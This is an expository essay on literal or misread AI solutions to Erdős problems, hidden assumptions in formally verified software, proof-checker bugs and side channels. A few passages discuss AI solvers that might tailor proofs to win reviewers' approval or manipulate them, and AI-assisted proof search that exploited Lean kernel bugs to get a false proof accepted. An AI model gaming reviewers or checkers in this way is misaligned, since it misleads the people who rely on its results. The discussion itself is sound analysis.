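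Aletheia answered yes, using a theorem that Chris Lambie-Hanson published in 2020. The theorem gives a graph with chromatic number ℵ₁ in which any finite subgraph that needs k colours, for k at least 3, has at least $2^{2^{k-3}}$ points. A subgraph with n points therefore needs at most log₂ log₂ n + 3 colours. The points of its most common colour form an independent set. With 65,536 points, for example, seven colours are enough, so this set has at least 9,363 points. The number of colours grows so slowly that, for every ε > 0, the independent set has more than $n^{1-\varepsilon}$ points once n is large enough.

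Mathematicians checked this argument by reading it (there was no Lean proof) and found it correct. The catalogue had copied the question accurately from a 1995 paper by Erdős. But after consulting outside experts, the team learned that Erdős had misstated the problem in that paper by leaving out the condition that the graph have only ℵ₁ points. He had stated it correctly in a joint paper of 1982 and in another paper of 1995.

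The effect of the missing condition is easiest to see in a stronger version of the problem, where the independent set must contain a fixed share of the points. A different DeepMind model solved that version as listed. The points of its graph are pairs (x, y) with x < y, taken from a very large ordered set, and edges join (x, y) to (y, z). Given any n of these pairs, we can toss a coin for each element of the ordered set and keep the pairs whose first element gets heads and second gets tails. No edge joins two kept pairs, because the shared element y would need both heads and tails. Each pair has a one in four chance of being kept, so some outcome keeps at least n/4 of them.

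The proof uses an ordered set with $2^{\aleph_1}$ elements to show that the graph has chromatic number ℵ₁. The graph therefore has more than ℵ₁ points, which the listed question allows but the intended one doesn't. The model's proof also contained an invalid step, which the team repaired by assuming the continuum hypothesis, the claim that no infinite size lies between those of the whole numbers and the real numbers. The team later found essentially the same argument in the 1982 paper.

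### Problem 728 and its missing upper bound

Erdős problem 728 shows a literal solution at its simplest. A copy of the catalogue's entry on primereboot gives the original wording. For sufficiently small C > 0 and ε > 0, are there infinitely many whole numbers a, b and n with a ≥ εn and b ≥ εn such that

$$a!\,b! \;\text{ divides }\; n!\,(a+b-n)! \qquad\text{and}\qquad a+b > n + C\log n\,?$$

If a = n, then a + b − n = b, so both sides of the divisibility condition equal n!·b!, and the condition holds because every number divides itself. The condition a ≥ εn holds whenever ε is below 1. Nothing limits b from above, so b = n meets the other conditions for every large n.

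The AlphaProof team reported a stranger family of solutions, with a = n + w + 1 and b = a!/n! − 1, for a large enough w. Here a!·b! = n!·(b+1)!, and (b+1)! divides (a+b−n)! because a + b − n = b + w + 1. For n = 10 and w = 10, b is about 14 trillion.

According to the catalogue's entry, Erdős presumably meant a and b to be at most n. That restriction rules out the second family, but a = b = n still works.

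Google DeepMind's formal version, on the page Google DeepMind's *Erdős Problem 728*, adds an upper bound instead. For every small enough ε, and for all constants C > 0 and C′ > C, there must be a solution with

$$C\log n \;<\; a+b-n \;<\; C'\log n.$$

With a = n, b now has to be larger than εn and smaller than C′ log n. If ε = 0.1, C′ = 2 and n = 1,000, b would have to be above 100 and below 14. Since n grows faster than log n, the choice a = n can work only for small n. For instance, a = 3, b = 2, n = 3 is a solution when C = 1 and C′ = 2. But the statement requires a solution for every pair of constants. Because n/log n is never below 2.7 for whole numbers n above 1, a = n fails for every n when C′ is smaller than 2.7ε.

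An intended solution has a and b well below n. A small example with a gap of 2 is a = 5, b = 3, n = 6, where 5!·3! = 720 divides 6!·2! = 1,440.

*Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (Sothanaphan, 2026) describes a case in which the intended question became clear only after the first machine proof. On January 4, 2026, Kevin Barreto announced a Lean proof that the prover Aristotle had produced from an informal argument by GPT-5.2 Pro. It settled one version of the problem, but nobody was sure that Erdős had meant that version. Participants in the catalogue's forum discussed the wording, agreed on which version to treat as the problem, and classed Barreto's proof as a partial result. The next day Barreto asked GPT-5.2 Pro whether its argument could be extended to the agreed version, and on January 6 Aristotle produced a formal proof of it.

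For any C₁ < C₂ and any ε below one half, the final theorem gives infinitely many solutions with a + b − n between C₁ log n and C₂ log n, and with a and b between εn and (1 − ε)n. It therefore satisfies the upper bound in the formal version and directly excludes a = n. When a theorem holds under several plausible repairs to the problem statement, people don't have to agree on exactly which one Erdős had in mind.

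### Problem 124 and the number 1

Problem 124 is about writing whole numbers as sums of powers of certain bases. The bases must be different and at least 3, and the fractions 1/(d − 1) for the bases d must add up to at least 1. The bases 3, 4 and 7 qualify, because 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/6 = 1. The problem is to determine whether, for any bases that qualify, every sufficiently large whole number can be written as a sum of their powers, using each power of each base at most once.

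The answer depends on whether 1, which is d⁰, counts as a power. If it does, there is a short proof. List all the powers in ascending order: 1, 1, 1, 3, 4, 7, 9, 16, and so on. If each number on such a list is at most 1 more than the sum of those before it, every whole number is a sum of entries, a fact known as Brown's criterion. To see that the condition holds, let x be the next number on the list. For a base d, the powers already listed are 1, d, …, up to $d^{m-1}$, and the next one, $d^m$, is at least x. Their sum is

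$$\frac{d^m-1}{d-1} \;\ge\; \frac{x-1}{d-1}.$$

Adding this up over all the bases gives at least x − 1, because the fractions 1/(d − 1) add up to at least 1.

The harder reading allows only powers from d¹ upwards, or from some higher exponent. Each base then loses at least 1 from its sum, and the argument no longer works. With 3, 4 and 7, for example, the numbers 1, 2, 5 and 6 can't be reached, so the question is whether all large numbers still can. The bases also can't have a common factor, since every sum would then be a multiple of it.

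Boris Alexeev ran Aristotle on the problem in November 2025, and within hours it found and formalized a proof of the easy reading. Terence Tao, quoted in a Hacker News discussion, explained that Erdős had stated the problem in three papers but left out a key hypothesis in two, which made it a consequence of Brown's criterion. Nobody had noticed this. Mindplex's *Harmonic's AI Aristotle claims solution to historic math puzzle* describes the result as a solution to a weaker variant of the problem Erdős intended. Alexeev had described his statement as a faithful formalization, in fact a strengthening, of the conjecture on the catalogue's page. Both descriptions are right, because the page's wording was the weaker variant.

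### Signs of a literal solution

A surprisingly short proof is the most obvious warning that a solution may have missed the problem's purpose, but some open problems are easy. Aletheia found a simple counterexample for problem 397 that was correct under the intended reading, and people later noticed that the problem was a variant of a question from a 2012 selection test for the Chinese olympiad team. An offhand remark in a 1981 paper, whose authors seemed unaware of Erdős's question, had already settled problem 1089, which was also in the study. A short proof is therefore a reason to check both the statement and the literature.

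A hypothesis that the proof never uses is another sign that a solution misses the problem's purpose. Problem 728 requires C and ε to be sufficiently small, but the solution a = b = n works for every C and for any ε up to 1. Erdős presumably expected this requirement to matter. With a formal proof, a reviewer can delete a hypothesis and see whether the proof still checks. An unused hypothesis can also be harmless, as was the extra one in the Lean version of problem 124.

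Extreme or degenerate examples are also worth checking closely. The 14 trillion in the example above is extreme, and a = b = n makes the divisibility condition trivial. Ben Green's problem 58, discussed earlier, failed at N = 1. It helps to ask whether someone in the field would accept the example as an answer from a colleague.

The answer to problem 75 showed few of these signs. It used a recent theorem, and the graph was not degenerate. The missing condition wasn't in the statement, so readers couldn't notice that the proof left it unused. Only people who knew the history of the problem could identify the mistake.

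### Revising the statement and giving credit

Once someone has found a solution that meets only the wording of a problem, the statement needs a revision that excludes it. People made such revisions before AI systems were involved. One Erdős problem takes two sets A and B that each contain at least a constant times √N of the numbers up to N, and asks whether there must be infinitely many equal, nonzero differences a₁ − a₂ = b₁ − b₂. Imre Ruzsa found a simple counterexample in which A contains the numbers whose binary digits are nonzero only in even places, and B contains those whose binary digits are nonzero only in odd places. Every whole number can then be written as a + b in exactly one way. Equal differences would give a₁ + b₂ = a₂ + b₁, so a₁ would equal a₂ and the difference would be zero. According to the copy on primereboot, Ruzsa then proposed a stronger condition on the sizes of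 the sets that makes the problem non-trivial again.

The old reading is worth keeping alongside the new one so that later readers can tell which question a published proof answers. For problem 124, Google DeepMind's *Erdős Problem 124* has separate theorems for the two readings and credits Alexeev and Aristotle only with the theorem that allows the power 1. The catalogue also lists both questions.

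Credit is harder to settle. In a Zulip Chat Archive discussion (2025), Thomas Bloom, who maintains the catalogue, called the proof for Problem 124 a correct proof of a problem that Erdős asked in at least one source. This description is more precise than "solved" or "unsolved".

Headline totals can hide these distinctions. AlphaProof Nexus, a DeepMind proof-search agent, resolved nine Erdős problems by the count in *Formal Conjectures*. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) report that these were nine formal statements from seven problems, and that only four of the seven problems were unambiguously resolved. For two others, the agent settled some of the parts or a variant, and the problems remain open.

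The answer to the seventh, problem 741, depends on what "density" means. As N grows, the share of the numbers up to N that belong to a set may approach a limit, which is the set's exact density. If the share keeps fluctuating, the upper density is the highest level it keeps returning to, and the lower density is the lowest. The agent disproved the claim for exact density and proved it for upper density, but the lower-density version is still open.

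### How two benchmarks choose a reading

FrontierMath Erdős consists of 68 conjectures that Bloom selected from the open problems in his catalogue. When a problem's wording could be read as several different questions, he chose the one that best captured its "spirit", usually the hardest. He also chose among the available Lean statements and reviewed 18 new ones produced by automatic translation.

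Choosing the hardest question is a sensible defence against easy loopholes, and the results suggest that it worked. With a budget of $300 per problem, GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems, and four other models solved none. Astra solved three more in further attempts, some with larger budgets, but 172 attempts on 56 of the remaining problems all failed. If those problems had a loophole as simple as a = b = n, Astra would probably have found it. However, the results can't show that the hardest question was the one Erdős meant.

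*OpenFrontiers* (Yao, Wang and Zhang, 2026) follows the posed question more closely. Its benchmark has 200 problems, 110 of them solved in 2026. A problem counts as solved only if the solution has the same quantifiers and scope as the question. Special cases don't count, nor do proofs that need a stronger hypothesis or work only for large n. Each Lean statement comes with a record of how its scope differs from the original. One AI reviewer compared each statement with its source, and another looked for loopholes that would make the statement easy to prove or refute.

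They rejected Vaught's conjecture, a famous problem, because of such a loophole. Roughly, the conjecture is that the number of countable models of a theory can't lie strictly between the size of the whole numbers and the size of the real numbers. If the continuum hypothesis is true, no size lies between the two, so this form of the conjecture follows without any argument about models.

If both of the benchmark's proof checkers accept a solution to an open problem, Yao and colleagues review the problem's statement before anyone claims a discovery, because an error in the statement is more likely than a discovery. The problem may also have been solved already. Three runs with web access produced accepted proofs for problems listed as open, but all of those problems had published solutions, so the list was probably out of date.

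### Literal and charitable solvers

Some of this work would be unnecessary if solvers interpreted questions charitably. A colleague who noticed that a = b = n solves problem 728 would assume Erdős had meant something else and keep working. Aletheia's 50 literal or misread answers took up time that mathematicians could have spent on more useful work.

The argument for literal solvers is that they are predictable. A reviewer who has the statement knows exactly what the proof establishes, and a trivial solution quickly exposes a bad statement. A charitable solver might repair the statement without telling anyone, and its repair could be wrong. In problem 728, for example, adding the reasonable-sounding condition that a and b are at most n doesn't exclude the trivial solution. In problem 741, the answer depends on which meaning of density the solver chooses, and a charitable solver might not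 report its choice. A charitable solver could also discard a correct counterexample because it conflicts with what the author expected. AlphaEvolve found a counterexample of this kind, polynomials that exposed a mistake in its users' argument.

An instruction to read a problem literally is clear only when the problem is stated formally. Informal terms such as "convolution" have several standard meanings, so a solver that reads ordinary prose has to choose one. To choose well, it needs to know a good deal about what people want and how they write.

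In their 2019 essay "Thoughts on Human Models", Ramana Kumar and Scott Garrabrant argue that researchers should look for ways to build useful advanced systems without human models, meaning representations of people, including their preferences. One reason is that human review provides more independent evidence about a system that lacks such models. If a system used a model of its reviewers to produce an answer, their approval is weaker evidence that the answer is good, because it may only look good to them. Kumar and Garrabrant also worry that systems with human models could manipulate people.

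The argument fits formal theorem proving well. A prover that has no information about reviewers cannot tailor a proof to them, so it does not disguise a literal solution such as a = b = n. A solver trained to win reviewers' approval might learn to avoid solutions that look trivial while still returning ones like the answer to problem 75, which misses the problem's purpose in a way that only specialists notice.

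But if a system avoids human models, someone else has to put the intended meaning into the formal statement. The separation is also incomplete in practice. GPT-5.2 Pro, which supplied the argument for problem 728, learned from human writing, so it contains a great deal of information about people. A literal solution does little harm only if someone inspects it before it takes effect, and the robot that parks in a cell to defeat its own assumptions would do so while running.

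### Returning several readings or asking

A solver can also report an ambiguity without resolving it. For problem 741, the most useful output would list the three meanings of density with the result for each. This works for one ambiguous term, but three terms with two meanings each give eight versions of a problem. The reader still has to decide which version matters.

If the person who set the task is available, it is better to ask them. As with TiCoder's questions about test cases, the best question is probably about a concrete example, such as "Should a = b = n count as a solution?" Most people can answer that more easily than they can write a complete set of hypotheses. But Erdős died in 1996, so the forum had to infer his meaning from his papers and the surrounding mathematics. A system also has to notice an ambiguity before it can ask about it, and the listed wording of problem 75 was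 clear but wrong.

Many misreadings have a simpler remedy. Giving Aletheia the catalogue's list of conventions with each problem would presumably have prevented most of the confusion over technical terms. In other cases, a solver could prove exactly the statement it was given, point out any hypothesis it didn't need, and propose a revised statement separately. The original task would change only if the problem's author accepted the revision.

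## Checking the assumptions around a verified program

Many of the assumptions in a theorem about a program concern things outside the program, for example, that the network delivers each message once, the disk finishes every write, and the compiler translates correctly. If one of these assumptions fails when the program runs on a real server, the theorem no longer applies to that server, and checking the proof will not reveal the failure.

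Unlike the intentions of a dead mathematician, these assumptions can be tested. The procedure has four steps:

1. Go through the network, disk, libraries, compiler, checker and hardware, and write down what the proof takes for granted about each. Some of this is in the formal model of the environment. Some of it, such as the assumption that there is enough memory, may not be written anywhere.
2. For each assumption, find the place where verified and unverified code meet. This is often the shim layer, the unverified code that connects a verified program to the network, disk and operating system.
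3. At that place, do whatever the real component is allowed to do. If the network may deliver a packet twice, deliver one twice.
4. If something breaks, either repair the unverified code so that the assumption holds, or weaken the assumption and redo the proof.

| Part | Typical assumption | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Network | every message arrives exactly once | drop, duplicate and reorder packets |
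| Disk | a write happens completely or not at all | stop the program in the middle of a write |
| Libraries | a request for memory returns the size requested | request zero bytes and the largest possible size |
| Compiler | the machine code behaves like the source | run the same tests on the output of several compilers |
| Checker | "verified" means that a check succeeded | submit a program that is plainly wrong |
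| Hardware | the formal model of each instruction is right | run the instruction on random inputs and compare |

### Sixteen bugs in three verified systems

For *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) spent more than eight months looking for bugs in three research prototypes, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. IronFleet and Verdi keep copies of a service on several servers so that it survives if some crash. The servers agree on the order of requests using the protocol MultiPaxos in IronFleet and Raft in Verdi. Chapar stores values under keys and is meant to provide causal consistency, which means no client sees an effect without also seeing its cause.

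They read the code and specifications, wrote tests, interfered with the network and the file system, and checked whether a bug in one system also occurred in the others. They found 16 bugs.

| System | Shim layer | Verification tools | Specification | Protocol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IronFleet | 0 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Verdi | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Chapar | 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

IronFleet has the fewest unverified components, which probably explains why its shim layer had no bugs. Nine of the 11 shim bugs in the other systems could make a server crash or hang.

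Several of Verdi's bugs came from overly optimistic assumptions about the operating system. The server code assumed that a single read from the network would return a client's whole request, and the server crashed when only part of it had arrived. To save disk space, the server regularly replaced its log with a snapshot of its current state, but it erased the old snapshot before the new one was safely on disk, so a crash in between lost data. On restart, it treated any failure to open the snapshot as a missing snapshot, so a temporary error, such as too many open files, could make it answer clients as if nothing had happened before the crash.

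Fonseca and colleagues classify one crash as a shim-layer bug, although it occurred while verified code was running. A function that collects the log entries a lagging server has missed calls itself once per entry, using more stack memory each time. When a server fell more than 500,000 requests behind, the stack overflowed and the leader crashed. The proof covered the function's result but not its memory use.

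### A packet that arrives twice

Chapar's servers send each other updates over UDP, a network protocol that may lose, duplicate or reorder packets. Fonseca and colleagues wrote a test with three clients on different servers:

1. Client A sets *key* to "NA". A's server sends this update to the other servers.
2. Client A sets *key* to "Request", and its server sends that update too.
3. Client B reads "Request" and responds by setting *key-effect* to "Reply".
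4. The network delivers a second copy of the update from step 1 to client C's server.
5. C's server checks whether it has already applied every update that this one depends on. It has, so it applies the old update again, which sets *key* back to "NA".
6. Client C reads *key-effect* and gets "Reply", then reads *key* and gets "NA".

Client C has the reply but not the request that caused it, which violates causal consistency. The check in step 5 stops a server from applying an update too early, but not from applying it twice. The algorithm's designers assumed a reliable network, so they didn't need a check for repeats.

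A lost packet is also harmful because clients of the receiving server never see the update it carried, and the same check then holds back every later update that depends on it.

Chapar's developers correctly answered that causal consistency is guaranteed if the network behaves as their model requires. UDP does not behave that way. The developers suggested adding acknowledgements, using a different network protocol, or changing the model to include reordering.

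### A request that runs twice

IronFleet's specification allowed a server to carry out the same request twice. Suppose a client asks a counter service to add 1. The server does so, but its answer gets lost, and the client sends the request again. The server should recognise the repeat and not add 1 a second time. IronFleet's code did this using a sequence number for each client's requests, so the gap didn't affect it.

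Fonseca and colleagues changed seven lines so that the server no longer recognized repeated requests, and it still passed verification. They also combined IronFleet's specification with that of its counter and proved that the combination allowed the counter to have any value after a single request to add 1. The specification was weak in the sense used earlier. The paper's toolkit can also find such gaps by mutation testing, though for one function it needed about 8,000 random attempts on average.

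The developers didn't accept that this was a bug. They had known about the gap, and their understanding of the guarantee didn't include running each request exactly once. An application could also filter out repeats itself. They added a code comment explaining this, which is useful because Fonseca and colleagues hadn't noticed the gap at first, and a programmer building a payment service on such a library would probably expect it to handle repeats.

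The other specification bug was in a Chapar example about photos. One client uploads a photo and then posts "Uploaded". Another client that sees the post should also be able to see the photo. The example was supposed to check this, but it checked that the post wasn't empty, which could never fail because the program reaches the check only if the post is "Uploaded".

### A verifier that accepted anything

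IronFleet relies on Dafny, which calls the solver Z3. The IronFleet package contained a 64-bit Z3 with 32-bit libraries, so Z3 crashed whenever it started. Dafny then printed a summary listing no errors, followed by a line reporting that the prover had died. NuBuild, the tool that ran Dafny on each file, stopped reading after the summary, so it reported success and built the program even if the program contained a false assertion.

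The faulty package was easy to replace, but the bug in NuBuild could have caused problems without it, for example when a computer ran out of memory during a long verification. A similar bug made Dafny report files as verified after the user had interrupted the check.

Testing the tools on a deliberately incorrect program would have exposed the NuBuild bug in minutes. Fonseca and colleagues recommend running this test on the machines that build the final product, because a tool that works on one machine may fail on another.

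### The toolkit and the unverified systems

The toolkit, PK, has several components. Small test programs take the place of Verdi's verified code and check whether the shim layer delivers messages and recovers the log intact. Another component sits between a server and the operating system, where it duplicates and reorders packets, cuts disk writes short and returns spurious errors. Others alter the source code or feed false programs to the verifier. PK detects 13 of the 16 bugs, missing the stack overflow, the useless photo check and the interrupted verification. Because Fonseca and colleagues built it after finding the bugs, we can't tell from this result how well it would do on a new system.

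To see what verification had achieved, the researchers also read a year of bug reports for four widely used systems without proofs (LogCabin, ZooKeeper, etcd and Cassandra). Of 555 confirmed bugs that affected correctness, 12 were protocol bugs, with at least one in each system. The researchers warn against comparing these totals with those for the verified systems, because the unverified systems are large products with many users and features, and their bugs came from user reports instead of a deliberate search.

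The absence of protocol bugs in the verified systems is still good evidence for the proofs, since experts looked hard for them and protocols are easy to get wrong. The paper attributes this to redundancy: an error in verified code survives only if the specification or the verifier has a matching error, whereas a single mistake in the shim layer can cause a bug on its own. But protocol bugs were also rare in the other systems, making up 12 of the 555 reported bugs, or about 2%. Most of the reported bugs were in storage (230) and management tools (160), and the three verified prototypes lack many of these features.

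### What a verified compiler trusts

CompCert is a C compiler with a machine-checked proof that the code it generates behaves like the source program, provided the source has no undefined behaviour. Users have still found bugs in it, including some that could produce wrong code without warning. In 2011, researchers who tested it found bugs in its front end, which was unverified at the time, but none in its verified optimisation passes.

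*The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler* (Monniaux and Boulmé, 2022) describes where such bugs can enter. Most of CompCert is written in the proof assistant Coq. A tool translates this code into the programming language OCaml and links it with handwritten OCaml code.

Coq has had about one critical bug a year. Monniaux and Boulmé don't worry much about these, because for one to matter, a developer would have to trigger it by accident, in a way that looks innocent, while adding a wrong optimisation that testing also misses. They know of no bug in the translation tool that led CompCert to generate wrong code, but they say the tool has had little testing because few other large projects use it.

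Errors can enter more easily where proved code calls outside code. A developer can declare in Coq that an outside function f always returns at least 3, and then link f to OCaml code that returns 0. The test "f is at least 3" then provably succeeds in Coq but fails when the program runs. Errors can also occur without a false declaration. In Coq, as in mathematics, a function called twice with the same input gives the same result. If the linked function counts its calls, it returns 1 and then 2, although the two results are provably equal in Coq.

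CompCert's developers avoid assumptions about what outside functions return. For example, the register allocator, which decides which values the processor keeps in its fastest storage, is complicated OCaml code. The compiler treats the allocator's output as a suggestion that it can check before use. This replaces an assumption about all possible outputs with a test of the one it uses. The check doesn't help where the formal model is wrong. Monniaux and Boulmé note that assembly instructions and calling conventions are typically hard to model in compilers, so developers rely on extensive testing for those parts.

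### A compression program with a faulty runtime

In 2026, ten AI agents wrote lean-zip, a version of the zlib compression library, and proved theorems about it in Lean. One of the main theorems is that compressing any data smaller than a gigabyte and then decompressing it returns the original:

$$\text{decompress}(\text{compress}(data)) = data.$$

kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes an attempt to break it. The author gave the code to a Claude agent without the theorems or documentation, so that the agent wouldn't give up on code it took to be correct. The agent ran 16 fuzzers, programs that feed in large numbers of altered files and watch for crashes, for about 19 hours. In 105,823,818 runs, it found no memory errors in the verified application code and two bugs outside it.

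One bug was in Lean's runtime, the code that every compiled Lean program uses for tasks such as reserving memory. To store an array of n bytes, the runtime reserved 24 + n bytes. If n is the largest 64-bit number, $2^{64}-1$, the sum is $2^{64}+23$, which doesn't fit in 64 bits, so only 23 remains. The program then reserves 23 bytes and reads as much of the file as it can into that space, overwriting the memory after it. Every version of Lean up to that time had the bug.

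The other bug was in the part of lean-zip that reads ZIP archives. Nobody had proved anything about this part. An archive lists the size of each compressed file, and lean-zip requested that much memory without comparing the number with the archive's actual size. A 156-byte archive that listed a size of several exabytes made the program crash.

In lean-zip, an attacker could trigger the runtime's overflow because the archive reader passed on the size stated in the file without checking it. Comparing that size with the archive's real size would have blocked both attacks, but other Lean programs would still have needed the runtime repair.

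The lack of memory errors is also probably due more to Lean than to the theorem, since ordinary Lean code can't write outside its arrays. The theorem covers only data that the program itself compressed, while fuzzers mostly feed a decompressor damaged files that no correct compressor would write.

### The dispute over libcrux

Cryspen, a company that makes verified cryptographic software, maintains a library called libcrux. In February 2026, the consultancy Symbolic Software (2026) reported several faults in Cryspen's libraries. It also recalled an incident from late 2025, when libcrux silently produced wrong cryptographic output on some platforms.

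Cryspen's chief research scientist replied a week later in *The strengths and limits of formal verification* (Bhargavan, 2026), taking the blame for the incident. The bug was in unverified code that replaced a hardware instruction and never ran on the machines he used for testing. Another fault was in an unverified wrapper. He wrote that nobody had yet found a bug in the verified code, and that he had seen the same pattern in HACL*, an older library he had worked on. In nine years, its developers had twice found errors in its specifications, while users had more often found bugs in its 1,800 lines of unverified C, for example on platforms the project didn't test.

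Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in Cryspen's Verified Code* disputes this with three examples from ML-KEM, a method for agreeing on encryption keys that is designed to withstand quantum computers. The simplest is about rounding. The standard defines decompression of a number y with d bits as 3329·y/2ᵈ, rounded to the nearest whole number. To round a division by N, add N/2 first and then drop the remainder. Here N is 2ᵈ, so the specification should have been

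$$\left\lfloor \frac{3329\,y + 2^{d-1}}{2^d} \right\rfloor, \qquad\text{but it was}\qquad \left\lfloor \frac{3329\,y + 1664}{2^d} \right\rfloor.$$

The number 1664 is right for compression, which divides by 3329, and the author apparently copied it from there. For d = 4 and y = 0, the specification gives 104 instead of 0. For d = 11, the specification agrees with the correct formula on about two thirds of the inputs, including 0, so Symbolic Software exaggerates when it claims that the two disagree on every input for each of the five values of d it lists. The specification is still wrong for all five values.

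The other specification error is a missing step in encryption. ML-KEM transforms polynomials into a form that is quicker to multiply, and the specification added a transformed polynomial to untransformed ones without converting it back. In the third example, a lemma in a proof stated that numbers between 0 and 4095 fit into a single bit.

According to Symbolic Software, libcrux's code is correct in both places where the specification is wrong. A complete proof that the code matches the specification should therefore have been impossible, and attempting one would have exposed the errors. Symbolic Software says the errors went unnoticed because the build settings accepted the relevant proofs without checking them, although the project's documentation listed the modules as verified. If so, the untested assumption was that the proofs had been checked.

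Bhargavan's post doesn't address these claims. It describes a process in which every change must pass verification again before it enters the library, which is hard to reconcile with what Symbolic Software reports. Symbolic Software is in an angry dispute with Cryspen, which it also accuses of blocking its account and then copying its fixes. But anyone can check its arithmetic, and the build settings are in the public repository.

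Proofs about fast code for Intel processors need a formal description of what each special instruction does, which they take as an axiom. Symbolic Software's *Even More Bugs in Cryspen’s libcrux* (2026) claims that one such description, used for the signature method ML-DSA, was wrong and made the proofs that rely on it unsound. Running the real instruction on random inputs and comparing the results with the description is an easy way to look for such errors.

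### The checker as an assumption

A false proof exposed the kernel bug that Lean 4.32.2 fixed. On July 25, 2026, Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, produced with AI assistance. The conjecture is that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you keep halving it when it is even and tripling it and adding 1 when it is odd. Three days later, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of False, and the Lean team had a fix an hour after his report. *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, by skybrian, quotes at length from the team's explanation of what went wrong.

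A type in Lean can contain itself inside another type, as when each node of a tree holds a list of trees. To handle this, the kernel generates a helper type. If the outer type had a parameter that none of its data used, the parameter disappeared from the helper type, and the kernel never checked the argument supplied for it. Someone could put an ill-formed expression there and derive False. Lean's front end, which processes the code people write, catches this, so the exploit had to bypass it and send the definition straight to the kernel.

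The team calls it an implementation bug, not a flaw in Lean's theory. But The Lean Language Reference acknowledges that the exploit also worked through comparator, the tool people use to check proofs from untrusted sources.

A second checker is the usual protection against a kernel bug. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* argues that a bug in one version of the kernel is unlikely to be in another. Here the second checker only narrowly worked. Nanoda, an independent checker written in Rust, didn't have the kernel's bug, but it had a different one that its author had fixed a week before the report. The Collatz "disproof" exploited both bugs, so a slightly older nanoda accepted it too. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence but can't rule out that the AI model had seen the report about nanoda. A third checker, lean4lean, shared the kernel's bug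 because its authors had copied that part of the design.

Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.0* (2026) lists more kernel fixes from August, including one for another bug that could affect users of comparator. For a separate bug, the release notes record a false proof that nanoda also accepted. Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* points out that people have found such bugs in Isabelle and many other proof assistants too.

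Someone who writes an honest proof will probably never trigger one of these bugs, for the reason Monniaux and Boulmé give about Coq. That argument is weaker when the proof comes from an AI system that tries thousands of approaches and keeps whatever the checker accepts. It makes sense to check such proofs with two current checkers that share no code.

### Did the proofs fail?

Programmers often object that reports of this kind blame formal proof for bugs in code that nobody had proved anything about. You wouldn't say a test suite had failed because of a bug in a file it didn't cover.

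The objection is right about lean-zip, since neither bug contradicts any of its theorems, although the title of the post suggests otherwise. It is also right about Fonseca's 11 shim bugs. It is wrong about NuBuild and the Lean kernel, which reported a valid proof when none existed. If Symbolic Software's account is accurate, the objection is also wrong about the libcrux proofs that the documentation listed as complete.

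Even where the proofs held, the criticism may be fair if the maker promised more than the theorem covers. kirancodes.me paraphrases the announcement of lean-zip as a guarantee that the program is entirely free of implementation bugs, but its archive reader had a bug. Bhargavan writes that he has learned to resist simplifying such guarantees for a larger audience, and that Cryspen is revising its documentation. A more accurate summary of the lean-zip theorem would be that compressed data under a gigabyte decompresses to the original if Lean's kernel, compiler and runtime work correctly and there is enough memory. A user who read that would know to test the archive reader.

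## Checking for side channels, which the specification does not describe

A side channel leaks information through behaviour that the formal model of a program leaves out. The usual model in a correctness proof describes a program as reading inputs, changing memory and returning outputs, with no clock, cache or power supply. A program can therefore return the right output for every input, with tools and hardware that meet every assumption of its proof, and still leak a secret to someone who times it or measures how much power the chip draws.

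### A comparison that stops early

Suppose a program compares each guess with a secret eight-letter password. Its specification requires it to answer "yes" exactly when the two are equal. The obvious program checks the letters from left to right and answers "no" at the first wrong one. This program meets the specification for every guess.

An attacker who sees only the answers may have to try every possible password, and there are

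$$26^8 = 208{,}827{,}064{,}576$$

of them. At a thousand guesses a second, that takes more than six years. An attacker who can also time the answers needs far fewer guesses. If the first letter is wrong, the program stops after one comparison, and if it is right, the program goes on to the second letter and takes slightly longer. At most 26 guesses therefore settle the first letter, another 26 settle the second, and so on, for a total of at most 26 × 8 = 208. Real measurements are noisy, so the attacker may have to repeat each guess, but even a thousand repetitions would bring the total to only 208,000.

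The repaired program compares all eight letters every time, counts the mismatches, and answers "yes" if the count is zero. It and the original both satisfy the specification, so a proof of correctness doesn't distinguish the safe program from the leaky one.

### Noninterference

Let O(x, s) stand for everything an observer can see when a program runs with public input x and secret s. The program is noninterferent if

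$$\text{for every } x \text{ and all secrets } s, s':\quad O(x,s) = O(x,s').$$

What the observer sees must not depend on the secret. An ordinary specification can be checked against one run at a time, but checking this property requires comparing two runs. The property's strength depends on what the observer is assumed to see. If that is only the output, a program can satisfy the property and still leak the secret through its running time.

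The password program can't satisfy the definition as it stands, because its answer depends on the password. The designer has to permit that leak explicitly, which cryptographers call declassifying the answer. The definition then requires equal observations only for secrets that give the same answer. If the guess is MAGAZINE, the answer is "no" for both the passwords MOUNTAIN and ELEPHANT. But the first program stops at the second letter for MOUNTAIN and at the first letter for ELEPHANT, so it violates noninterference if O includes time. The repaired program makes eight comparisons in both cases.

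### Why refinement can lose secrecy

Large verification projects often work by refinement. They start from an abstract specification that leaves some choices open and prove that a more detailed program does only what the specification allows. This preserves the correctness of outputs, but it can fail to preserve secrecy.

Buckley, Sison and colleagues (2023), in *Proving the Absence of Microarchitectural Timing Channels*, give the example of a random-number function whose specification allows it to return any integer. A program that returns the value of a secret variable is a valid refinement, because that value is an integer. The same thing happens with a secret that is either 1 or 2:

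| | Output if the secret is 1 | Output if the secret is 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | 1 or 2 | 1 or 2 |
| Program A | 1 | 1 |
| Program B | 1 | 2 |

The specification allows the same outputs whatever the secret is. Both programs refine it, but program B reveals the secret. A specification that leaves out running time has the same gap. It allows any running time for any secret, so the programmer, compiler and processor together determine the actual time.

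One solution is to write a specification that fixes everything an observer can see. The seL4 kernel's developers did this in their original confidentiality proofs. It doesn't work for running time, which depends on the order in which a program accesses memory, because neither C nor the processor's instruction set fixes that order completely.

### From passwords to Spectre

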